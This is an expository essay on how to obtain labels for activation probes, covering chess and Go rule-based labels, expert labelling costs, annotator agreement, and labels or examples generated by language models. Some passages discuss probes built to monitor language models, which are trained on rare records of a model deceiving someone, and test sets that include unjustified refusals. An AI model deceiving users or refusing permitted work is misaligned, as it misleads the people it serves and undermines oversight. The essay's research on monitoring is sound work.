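If a label and a network differ in a consistent way, the probe's largest errors should have something in common. McGrath and colleagues tested this with Stockfish's total evaluation. They used a probe on the tenth layer of the fully trained network and picked out the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

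This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if Black's queen could be taken in half of all positions, the chance that it could be taken in all of 12 independent positions would be about 1 in 4,096. The researchers also say this was the first combination of feature, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff.

The probe and the label disagree because the two programs search differently. When pieces are being exchanged, Stockfish searches further ahead before it evaluates the position, so its evaluation formula does not need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the next capture into account. The two differ most when one side has taken a queen and the other is about to take back, because the formula still counts a queen that will soon be gone. In those positions,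 the probe's "error" is arguably closer to the truth than the label.

The analysis covers only the most extreme errors, so it does not show how much of the remaining error has a similar cause. McGrath and colleagues think most errors are probably simple failures of the probe. Still, patterns like this one can help researchers revise a definition.

### The same name in a different data set

Even with a perfect rule, researchers have to choose which inputs to label, and this choice can change what a probe learns. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a network that classifies photographs into 365 types of scene. The researchers explained the network twice, once with each of two collections of images in which people had labelled the objects.

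The two collections often produced very different explanations. The features that best predicted the network's "hockey arena" output were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with one collection, and a plaything and a road with the other. The researchers also used each collection to name 123 units of the network, and 60 of them received very different names. One unit was labeled a pool table detector using the first collection and a horse detector using the second. Each collection can supply only the names it contains, which may account for some of the disagreement.

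Ramaswamy and colleagues then fitted probes for 32 features that both collections label. The probes worked well, with average AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.88. They compared the two directions for each feature using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was below 0.1.

Later work suggests caution in interpreting that number. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes on separate sets of 500 comments from a single data set, and their average cosine similarity was only 0.25. Some of this variation is sampling noise. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that the variance of such directions falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of randomly drawn comparison examples. A low cosine similarity therefore means little without a baseline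 from repeated samples of the same data.

A better test is to apply a probe trained on one data set to another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using probes that separate true from false statements in language models. Probes trained on any one of the data sets covering definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics worked well on the others. But they failed almost completely, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model had dropped its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them, so the model had a direction that worked for every case, but the narrower labels had not been enough to find it.

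Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well these probes transferred, while a version that gives more weight to the directions along which the activations vary most explained 98%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, so two probes could point in different directions and still make similar predictions. The low cosines in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, and the changes in the names and explanations are more convincing.

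The choice of negative examples also matters. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, probed a skin-cancer classifier for features that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random images as negatives, the probes were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers used negatives that lacked the structure in question, such as images without visible vessels. But probes for opposite features then often became more similar to each other than to any other probe. The researchers suspect this happened because each pair shared the same negatives. The probes for regular and irregular vessels may both have learned mainly to detect vessels.

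Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on expert-labelled chess positions from ordinary games and tested them on Chess960. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all six features and all three types of probe. Even control of the centre became harder to detect, although the central squares are the same in both games. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the two sets of labels came from different sources, so what counted as a clear example may have changed too. Labelling both sets of positions with the same programmed rule would have ruled this out.

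### The advantage of a definition that people can read

The strongest defence of programmed definitions is that people can see where the definitions go wrong. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz argues that a set of examples does not fully determine what a concept means. A network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane, and both descriptions can fit every picture in the set.

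In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 features, such as horses, and collected pictures without the feature that the probe wrongly marked as positive. They then trained a second probe using only these mistakes as its positive examples. Although the second probes had never seen a real example of the feature, they correctly classified 74% of test images on average, compared with 81% for the first probes. Much of the first probes' accuracy may therefore come from things that tend to accompany the feature, such as fields or fences in the case of horses.

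A probe trained on programmed labels can still learn something that usually accompanies the feature instead of the feature itself, because it learns from examples. To separate the two, researchers can make new examples, as Litman did by editing chess positions. This requires knowing exactly what the feature is, which a rule specifies.

An explicit definition also makes errors easier to diagnose. McGrath and colleagues could explain the 12 positions with a capturable queen because they knew how Stockfish calculates its score and what it leaves to the search. The same pattern would have been much harder to interpret if the labels had been an unnamed annotator's opinions.

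Finally, rules are easy to correct. A Go player who reads that a wall is four stones in a line can object that the stones also need to face open space, and a programmer can add that condition and relabel every position. Correcting the keyword "wall" would mean rereading thousands of comments to work out what each annotator meant. Some rules are harder to fix, such as the eye rule, because a program would have to decide which enemy stones are dead, and that can require strong play. But Tomlin and colleagues could state this flaw in one sentence, so users of the labels know which positions to distrust.

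## Buying a small number of expert labels

When a feature is too hard to capture in a rule, as eyes in Go can be, researchers can pay experts to label the inputs. The labels then reflect what an expert means by the feature, including the parts that nobody has managed to write down. The main obstacle is the cost, which is roughly

features × inputs × seconds per label × labellers per input

McGrath and colleagues used 160,000 positions for each numerical feature in their AlphaZero study, across the training, tuning and test sets. If an expert needed 30 seconds per position, labelling one feature would take about 1,333 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Having three experts label each position would take 4,000 hours in total. McGrath and colleagues wrote functions for 116 features, and one expert would need about 155,000 hours to label that many.

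This product overstates the expert time needed when several features share the same inputs. Most of the 30 seconds probably goes on understanding the position, and an expert who has understood it can answer several questions. If understanding takes 25 seconds and each answer takes 5, labelling ten features takes 75 seconds per position instead of 300. The saving is smaller for rare features, because each needs its own positive examples.

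Using fewer inputs would save much more. McGrath and colleagues could use 160,000 positions because their labels cost almost nothing, but a probe may not need that many.

### How few labels a probe needs

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for finding directions in AlphaZero's activations from few examples. They mainly wanted to discover new chess ideas without labels, but they first tested the method on features with known labels. For each feature, they looked for a vector v, with one weight per activation, that solves

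minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every pair

Here z⁺ is the list of activations for a position with the feature, z⁻ is the list for a position without it, and d is the number of activations. The constraints require only that the first position scores at least as high as the second, so the method doesn't need a cutoff between "yes" and "no". Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero. (Read literally, v = 0 satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum, so a working version also has to rule out zero, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.)

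They scored each vector by the share of constraints that held on unseen positions. When the pairs are random, this share estimates the AUC.

Their simplest features were whether the board contains a queen, rook, bishop, knight or pawn. For each piece, they took 100 positions from grandmaster games and made 100 matching positions by removing the piece. In the last layer of the network's main body, 99% of the constraints held on unseen positions. The method often came close to its full accuracy with 10 training examples. However, a program could have labelled these positions. The task was also easier because the two boards in each pair differ only in the piece.

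The Strategic Test Suite is closer to what an expert would be paid to produce. Experts sorted its 1,500 chess puzzles into 15 strategic themes, such as open files and knight outposts (knights on advanced squares that enemy pawns can't easily attack). Schut and colleagues used 14 themes. On average, 92% of the constraints held, and the method needed only 10 to 25 examples to come close to that.

For each puzzle, AlphaZero's search provided a preferred continuation and a clearly worse one. The constraints required the vector to score positions along the preferred line at least as high as those along the worse line. The experts' labels determined how the puzzles were grouped, but the search determined which positions counted as positive, and no constraint compared positions that have the theme with positions that lack it. A direction that tracked AlphaZero's own evaluation could therefore satisfy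 many of the constraints whatever the theme was. Testing each theme's vector on the puzzles from the other themes would be one way to check for this.

Schut and colleagues checked whether the vectors affect play by shifting the activations slightly along a theme's vector and counting how often the network's preferred move solved the theme's puzzles. The network solved more puzzles after the shift, and the increase was largest for the vectors with the highest test scores. The vectors are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the training examples, though a direction for "good for the player to move" might also improve the network's choices.

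The test sets were small too. A theme with 100 puzzles leaves only 10 or 20 for testing. Even if a vector gets all of 10 unseen puzzles right, its true success rate could be as low as 74%, because a vector with that rate would get all 10 right about 5% of the time. The average over 14 themes is more reliable than the score for any one of them.

More labels don't always help. Schut and colleagues drew on 30,000 positions for features from Stockfish's evaluation code, but only 76% of the constraints held on average. Some features may be harder to read from the activations, however many examples the researcher has.

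*On the Performance of Concept Probing*, by de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), measured how the amount of training data affects probe accuracy. It tested five types of probe on eight image-classifying networks, for features such as whether a bird has a yellow belly or a traffic sign is triangular. For features relevant to the network's task, accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 training examples. With 250, the probes reached 97.3% of their highest measured accuracy on average.

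That last figure understates the effect of a small training set on errors. If a probe's highest accuracy is 90%, then 97.3% of it is 87.6%, so the error rate rises from 10% to 12.4%, or about a quarter more mistakes. That is still acceptable for many purposes, because the aim is usually to find out whether a feature is present and at which layers, and an expert could label 250 positions in about two hours.

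De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also probed for features that were irrelevant to the network's task. Those probes needed more examples and still scored much lower. A low score from a small training set is therefore hard to interpret, because the network may not represent the feature or the probe may just need more labels. A learning curve can help to tell which. The researcher fits the probe to 50, 100 and 200 labels in turn, and if accuracy is still climbing at 200, it is too early to conclude that the network does not represent the feature.

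Two of their other findings are useful when labels are scarce. Training a probe on the same inputs as the network didn't measurably reduce the probe's accuracy on new inputs. Larger networks also didn't need more labels, although they give the probe more weights to fit. Enlarging a network without changing its performance on its own task raised probe accuracy slightly, by 1.8% at the largest sizes tested.

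### A handful of positives among many negatives

For rare features, positive examples are usually the ones in short supply. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studies this problem with AI monitoring in mind. A company might have thousands of records of a language model behaving well and only a few of it deceiving someone. Balancing the two classes, as is usual, would discard almost all the records of good behaviour.

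One experiment compared balanced training sets with sets that contained all the available negatives, which numbered 1,750 for detecting spam emails and 340 for detecting dishonest answers. The training examples were weighted so that the negatives didn't outweigh the few positives, and every probe was tested on equal numbers of each. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was zero for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty.

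The negatives help because they capture how activations normally vary, which lets the probe ignore differences unrelated to the feature. This benefit may not carry over to other kinds of input. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUC by only 0.012 and slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate.

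Results will probably be worse for an expert's feature. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple idea for a modern language model, and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with subtle misbehaviour. They also kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when prompted, because they wanted to test whether a probe can find information the model already has. Researchers usually don't know whether a network represents a feature such as sente, and they use the probe to find out.

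The averages also cover only the five types of probe with the highest AUC for 1 to 10 positives. This makes the results look a little better than a user could expect, because someone with three positive examples couldn't spare any to find out which types those were. Such a user couldn't spare examples for tuning either, so Tyagi and Heimersheim left the probes' settings untuned.

Whether an expert has to label the negative examples depends on how common the feature is. If one position in 200 has it, a researcher can label 1,750 random positions negative without checking them. About nine of these labels will be wrong, which should do little harm. If the feature appears in 40% of positions, about 700 of the labels would be wrong, so an expert would have to check each one.

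Positive examples of a rare feature take a long time to find. If one position in 200 has the feature, an expert looking through random positions would have to check about 2,000 to find ten examples, which takes nearly 17 hours at 30 seconds each. The expert can therefore collect ten positives quickly only if they already know where to find them, for example in a puzzle book or in memorable games. Such examples are often unusually clear, so the probe may learn only the textbook version of the feature.

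### Asking for more than yes or no

Another way to reduce the cost is to get more information from each answer. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit. If an expert sees four items, picks the one with the most of some quality and labels it yes or no, there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible answers, or up to three bits. If the expert ranks all four and marks where "yes" turns into "no", there are 24 possible orders and 5 places for the mark, which gives 120 possible answers, or up to 6.9 bits.

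*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning method around such questions. The main task was to sort words into positive and negative, using a linear classifier on 300 numbers that represent each word. This classifier is essentially a probe, and the method relies on a property that probes often have: the further a word lies from the boundary, the more strongly people tend to rate it as positive or negative. A ranking of four words therefore shows the order in which they should lie along the classifier's direction, as well as which side of the boundary each belongs on.

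The method also chooses which words to ask about. It keeps a range of classifiers that fit the answers so far and looks for words on which they disagree. Suppose half of these classifiers give a word a 95% chance of being positive and the other half give it 5%. The average is 50%, so the answer is uncertain by one bit. Each classifier is uncertain by only 0.29 bits, so the answer should provide about 0.71 bits of information about which classifiers are right. For a neutral word such as "table", every classifier might predict 50%. The answer would also be uncertain by one bit, but it would provide no information about which classifiers are right.

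Plain labelling took more than 2,000 answers to reach 75% accuracy with randomly chosen words, and 1,310 with deliberately chosen words. The table below gives the results for deliberately chosen words. The last two columns show the number of answers multiplied by the time per answer and by the number of words per question, respectively.

| Type of question | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds per answer | Total time | Words shown |
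|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes | 1,310 |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes | 1,872 |
| Rank four and mark the cutoff | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes | 764 |

Picking from four words needs 64% fewer answers than plain labelling but saves only 47% of the time, and ranking needs 85% fewer answers but saves only 42% of the time, because each answer takes longer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues make the same point and recommend choosing the type of question that provides the most information per second. For their words and interface, this was ranking ten words at a time, which cut total time by more than 57% compared with plain labels.

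The savings might be very different for chess positions. People can glance at four words and pick one in 6.5 seconds, or 1.6 seconds per word, but no one can evaluate four unfamiliar chess positions that quickly. Suppose understanding a position takes 30 seconds and comparing positions takes negligible time. Plain labels would then take 10.9 hours, picking 15.6 hours and ranking 6.4 hours. Picking would be slowest because the expert has to study four positions to label one. Ranking would still save time because it uses what the expert learned about all four.

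These numbers are based on the assumption that experts answer as consistently as the simulated respondents in the study. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues generated the answers from existing crowd ratings of words and took the response times from separate tests with crowdworkers. Experts might rank strategic positions less consistently than people rank words, which would reduce the benefit of ranking.

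They also tried a subtler quality, the beauty of landscape photographs, using activations from an image network. After 2,000 plain labels, the classifier was less than 65% accurate. Ranking reached 63% accuracy with 84% fewer answers than labelling. The crowd's ratings of a photograph vary widely, so the labels are probably part of the difficulty. Comparisons may be more useful for features of this kind, since people can often agree that one picture is more beautiful than another without agreeing on what counts as beautiful.

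The inputs chosen for labeling are the ones the current classifiers are least certain about. They aren't typical, so a probe's accuracy on them is a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and researchers need a separate, randomly chosen set for testing. The inputs that are most informative for one layer's probe may also be less useful for a probe at another layer.

### A perfect fit proves nothing

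A linear probe can match even random labels if it has few enough training examples, and the exact limit is easy to work out. With d activations, the probe has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 numbers in total. Asking it to give n chosen scores to n inputs means solving n equations of the form

w·zᵢ + b = cᵢ

If n is at most d + 1 and the inputs are in general position (roughly, none of them is redundant), these equations have a solution for every choice of labels. With 1,024 activations, as in the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues probed, a linear probe can split up to 1,025 positions into any two groups. In AlphaZero's layers, the limit is 16,385. A hundred expert labels are far below both limits, so some linear probe would fit them perfectly even if the expert had labelled each position at random.

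Limiting the probe to a few activations offers only limited protection against fitting chance patterns when there are few labels. If five of ten positions are labelled positive at random, a given activation has a 1 in 252 chance of being higher for all five positives than for all five negatives, because there are 252 ways to choose five positions from ten. If the 16,384 activations in a layer were independent and had no ties, about 65 of them would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. A vector with a single non-zero weight could then satisfy every constraint in Schut and colleagues' method, even though the labels are random. Real activations are far from independent, so the actual number will differ.

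With 20 positives and 20 negatives, there are about 138 billion ways to choose the positives, so the chance that any single activation separates them is negligible, but combinations of activations still can. Even on a small budget, the researcher therefore has to buy held-out labels as well. Cross-validation is one way to get more use out of a small number of labels. The researcher divides them into, say, five parts, fits the probe to four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set.

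### How much 40 test positions can show

The Chess960 study used 40 positions per feature. Its annotators had Elo ratings above 2200, roughly master strength, and each position was meant to be a clear example of its feature. Lomasov and colleagues fitted sparse vectors to the Strategic Test Suite, and their accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.60% on ordinary chess to 72.36% on Chess960.

The standard error of the second figure is

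√(0.7236 × 0.2764 / 40) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore about 58% to 86%, which includes the accuracy on ordinary chess. The test may also have used more positions than this, since Lomasov and colleagues don't explain how they chose the examples without an outpost. If they added 40 of them, the standard error would be 5 points and the range would be about 63% to 82%. That is just below 83.60%, but the figure for ordinary chess has its own sampling error. On either count, the fall for knight outposts could be mostly chance.

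The six features together provide stronger evidence. The accuracy of the sparse vectors fell by 8.2 points on average, with a standard error of about 3.2 points, counting 40 test positions per feature for Chess960 and 100 for ordinary chess. The overall fall is therefore probably real. The other two types of probe used the same positions, so their results aren't independent evidence.

Forty positions per feature are therefore enough to detect a general fall in accuracy but not to rank the features. For control of the centre, the accuracy of the sparse vectors fell by 4.3 points, well within the sampling error for one feature. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would have required about 320 test positions per feature. That is more than the 250 examples that were nearly enough to train de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' probes, so with a small budget, testing may cost more than training.

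### When experts disagree

All of this assumes that the labels are right. Lomasov and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, so readers can't tell how much of the probes' error comes from the labels. Measuring agreement requires at least two experts to label some of the same inputs independently.

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Suppose that two experts each mark 10% of positions as having a feature. If they did so at random, they would both say "yes" in 1% of cases and both say "no" in 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

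kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two experts agree on 90% of positions and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each expert marked half of the positions instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

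The chest X-ray study by Jain and colleagues shows how low agreement can be in medicine. The report labels omitted 101 enlarged hearts that were labeled from the images, so the two sets of labels agreed on at most 399 of the 500 studies, or 80%. Kappa is therefore at most about 0.61, whatever the total number of enlarged hearts. These figures don't measure how much radiologists differ when they look at the same image, since one set of labels came from written reports.

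The image labels came from a panel and also took a lot of specialist time. Five radiologists reading 500 studies each makes 2,500 readings, or about 83 hours at an assumed two minutes per reading. The panel could label several conditions in each reading, which reduces the time per label, but the data set is still small compared with those labeled by programs.

Disagreement often comes from unclear instructions. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled part of a well-known collection of bird photographs, following a field guide and counting a feature only if it was visible in the picture. They judged 18.2% of the original labels for 11 features to be wrong. In 93.4% of these cases, the original label marked a feature as present when they judged it absent. Half the original labels in their sample were positive, so about a third of those positives were wrong by their standard. Some of the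 original annotators may have followed a different rule, such as marking the features a species normally has.

These mistakes reduced the probes' accuracy more than random ones did. Training on the original bird labels reduced it by 13.1% in relative terms, while flipping 20% of the training labels at random reduced it by 9.3%. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to the pattern in the mistakes, which mostly affected the positive examples. Written instructions with examples of borderline cases could prevent many errors of this kind, and they cost much less than additional labels.

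Agreement between experts also limits the score that a probe can reach. Suppose that two experts agree on 80% of a balanced set, and that each makes mistakes equally often and independently. If e is the share of labels that each gets wrong, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

and e is about 0.11. Even a perfect probe would then match either expert only 89% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this might take the missing 11% as a sign that the network represents the feature imperfectly.

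The majority vote of three such experts would be wrong only about 3.5% of the time, which raises the limit to 96%. This holds only if their mistakes are independent. Players who have studied the same books may share misconceptions, in which case they will often agree and the vote will correct few of their mistakes.

Kappa alone doesn't show whether experts are careless or mean different things by the same word. Researchers can find out by asking each expert to relabel some of the positions a few weeks later. If experts usually repeat their own labels but often contradict one another, they are probably applying different definitions. A majority vote would then mix those definitions, and it may be better to fit a separate probe to each expert's labels.

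Random mistakes in training labels do only moderate harm, so it is sensible to have one expert label each training position and three label each test position. For 250 training positions and 320 test positions, that makes 1,210 labels, or about ten hours of work at 30 seconds each, compared with 1,333 hours for 160,000 positions. The estimate of 250 comes from image networks and features relevant to their task, so a subtle chess or Go feature could need more. If the feature is rare, finding positive examples would take extra time.

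## Letting a language model do the labelling

Ten hours of expert work is manageable for one feature, but a hundred features would take half a year. For features of text, a language model can now do most of that work. Researchers put a written definition of the feature into a prompt and ask the model whether each input has the feature. The definition then serves as the labelling function. For example, nobody has reduced envy to a set of rules, but a program that calls a language model can label any sentence for it cheaply and without asking a person. This makes envy automatically decidable if the model's answers are good enough.

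Labelling with a language model is fast and cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several models make 5,003 judgements against written criteria. The cheapest of the three general-purpose models took 14 minutes and cost less than two dollars. An expert who spent 30 seconds on each judgement would need about 42 hours.

Labelling still depends on human judgement. Part of that judgement is now in the definition, which anyone can read and criticise. The rest is in the model's training, which nobody can inspect the way a programmer can inspect a rule for walls in Go.

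### Labelling inputs that already exist

Researchers use language models in two ways, the simpler of which is to label real inputs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that flags conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences. To test it, the researchers drew roughly 1,000 to 4,000 items at random from each of several collections, including medical records, social media posts and prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the stakes of each item from 1 to 10 and rated its confidence on the same scale. The researchers discarded items with a score of 4 to 7 or low confidence, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes items.

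Discarding the borderline conversations makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. A monitor in real use would have to classify those conversations too, so its accuracy would probably be lower.

### Writing examples to order

Labelling real inputs doesn't help much if positive examples are rare or private. The alternative is to have the model write them. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy:

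1. They drafted a definition, labelled some generated examples by hand, and looked for criteria they had applied without writing them down. They added these to the definition and repeated the process two or three times.
2. They took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, to use as templates.
3. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one passage with the feature and one without it, copying the sentence structure but changing the meaning. One pair for ambition contrasts "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with "I need the followers to see this".
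4. GPT-4o then labelled every passage afresh from the definition, and the researchers kept only the pairs with opposite labels.
5. They removed pairs that named the feature outright, for example with the word "jealous".

This left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages per feature. To check the labels, they compared GPT-4o's answers with hand labels for 360 to 600 examples per feature. The two matched 98% of the time for ambition, 93% for envy, and 92% for both investigation and democracy.

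These figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers revised each labelling prompt until it passed 90% on the hand-labelled examples, so they used the same examples to revise the prompts and to test them. For ambition and envy, they also dropped the examples on which their four annotators were unsure or divided. Only one person labelled the examples for the other two features. The annotators were students, and Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that some cases were quite subjective.

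### How many generated examples a probe needs

A language model can easily generate many examples, but even a large set can leave out some of the situations in which the feature occurs. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied this for three features: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty fitted probes to between 10 and 590 of these conversations and tested the probes on 14 sets of conversations, each representing one kind of case. For instruction-following, one set contained unjustified refusals and another contained answers that contradicted a document the user had supplied.

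The learning curves differed sharply across the three concepts. Checkervarty summarised each curve by its half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half of the total improvement in AUC. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. With prompts that described the kinds of test conversation, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered the AUC of the high-stakes probes by at most 0.024 and that of the instruction probes by between 0.08 and 0.21.

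One possible explanation is that instruction-following is harder to learn. To test this, Checkervarty trained some probes only on examples of the same kind as the test set, and others on all kinds mixed together. Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind and scored them on the others. The table gives medians, first for generated examples and then for real ones.

| Feature | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | AUC on the other kinds |
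|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Reply follows instruction | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

When a probe is trained and tested on a single kind of text, all three features need about the same small number of examples. The features differ in how well the probe then works on other kinds. A probe trained to recognise high-stakes medical notes also does well on high-stakes chats, but one trained on real refusals performs close to chance on most other failures to follow instructions.

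Checkervarty turns this into a rough budgeting rule. If a feature has K kinds, and T is the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and scored on the others, then a mixed set needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of the right kind alone. When T is 1, any kind will do and R is 1. When T is 0.5, the kinds teach the probe nothing about one another and R is K. For real instruction data, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R is about 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. On real examples the rule came within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 test sets, and on generated ones for 8 of 13.

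Someone must list the kinds before the rule can be used, and an expert's knowledge would help most at that step. When the prompt only defined instruction-following and gave an example, 590 generated conversations produced a mean AUC of just 0.71. Describing the six kinds in the prompt raised this to between 0.84 and 0.93 for three of the four generators. Checkervarty wrote those descriptions knowing how the test sets had been built, knowledge that someone monitoring unfamiliar conversations would lack.

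### Learning the writer's style

A probe can also do well on generated examples by detecting how the model writes when asked for a positive one. McKenzie and colleagues found that their first prompts produced messages that relied on a few telling words, so they had GPT-4o write pairs of situations first and then pairs of messages that were as similar as possible. They also removed the messages with the most revealing words. Even so, a classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on their training data.

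The study of ambition and envy has a similar weakness. For ambition, a probe reached 87% accuracy on the average of the word vectors that enter Llama-3-8B, before any layer had combined the words. A probe on the last word's activations in the final layer reached 92%. Most of this accuracy is therefore possible without the network having worked out that a passage is about ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues point out that averaging fails on longer stories, where a probe on single words could still follow ambition as it came and went. Following ambition through a story is better evidence that the network represents it, but a language model wrote and labelled these stories too.

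Shuffling the training labels reduced accuracy to about 50%, but this kind of control task can't show whether a probe relies on meaning or style.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that a probe can have a high AUC and still respond to an irrelevant property. Let T be 1 if an input has the feature and 0 if not, and let N be 1 if it has some irrelevant property, such as a turn of phrase, and 0 if not. A probe whose score is T + 0.5N gives every positive input 1 or 1.5 and every negative input 0 or 0.5. Its AUC is 1, the same as for a probe whose score is T alone, even though its score changes whenever N does.

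Klein then measured the effect in real probes. One experiment trained probes to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. Changing only the names and gendered words moved the probes' scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions' scores, even among probes with statistically equivalent AUCs. In another experiment, on product reviews, probes came to rely on first-person writing when the training set linked it to whether a review was negative, though the two are almost unrelated in real reviews. Breaking the link in the training data removed most of the systematic effect.

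Klein didn't train probes on generated text, but the second result suggests that if a generator's positive examples happen to share a style, a probe may learn that style even if it doesn't indicate the feature in real text. Careful design doesn't always prevent this kind of error. McKenzie and colleagues' finished probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency".

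Too much generated data can make probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim started with one to ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o mini write more. Doubling the number of positives with generated emails raised the AUC of the best probes by 0.026, about as much as finding twice as many real ones. Multiplying the number of positives by 10 or 20 reduced performance, especially when there were very few real emails. The researchers suspect that the probes overfitted to the model's style, and when they read the generated emails, some were nearly identical.

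Comparing scores on generated and real text can exaggerate the problem, however. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict a text's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B. The best F1 score was 0.98 on passages written by a language model and 0.71 on CORE, an existing collection of web texts. But the generated set had five genres, including computer code, which is easy to tell from a story, while CORE had eight, including news, opinion and general information, which overlap. The researchers also trained separate probes for the two sets and never tested a probe from one on the other. The gap may therefore have little to do with who wrote the texts.

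Checkervarty's comparison is cleaner because the feature and the test set stay the same. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind levelled off at an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00. Those trained on generated conversations of the same kind levelled off at about 0.95 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and at 0.84 for instruction-following. Because the scores had levelled off, more generated conversations would not have closed the gap.

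Generated examples are still useful. McKenzie and colleagues' probe learned only from GPT-4o's writing and had an average AUC above 0.91 on the other collections, most of them written by people, so it can't have depended on GPT-4o's style alone. Adding 32 examples from the collection in question improved it further, and the generated examples still helped when there were up to 256 real ones. It therefore makes sense to use generated text to supplement real examples, and to test only on real ones.

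### Whether the labeller knows enough

Even after a style is removed from the training set, a labeller that misunderstands the feature will get real examples wrong too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same written guidelines that specialists had followed, then compared the models' labels with the specialists'. They used 200 examples from each of five data sets in finance, law and biomedicine. Without special prompting, the four general-purpose models matched the specialists on 84% to 87% of examples in a legal task on contracts, but on only 43% to 47% in another legal task. Asking these models to reason step by step usually lowered their accuracy slightly. Two models built for longer reasoning did a little better, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

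The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, but the contrast between the two legal tasks is more likely to last. Given full guidelines for both tasks, the same models did well on one and badly on the other, so a researcher can't infer from a model's general legal ability that it will label a particular feature correctly.

Newer results are also uneven. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared a language model's judgments of answers to altered exam questions with 927 annotations by medical experts. Cohen's kappa was 0.649, which is substantial agreement but too low to treat the two as interchangeable. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three 2026 models on grading essays by language learners. The models' grades exactly matched the human label in 14% to 30% of cases, while an individual rater matched the other raters'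 average in 51%. A model Perplexity trained specifically for such decisions reached 47% to 51%.

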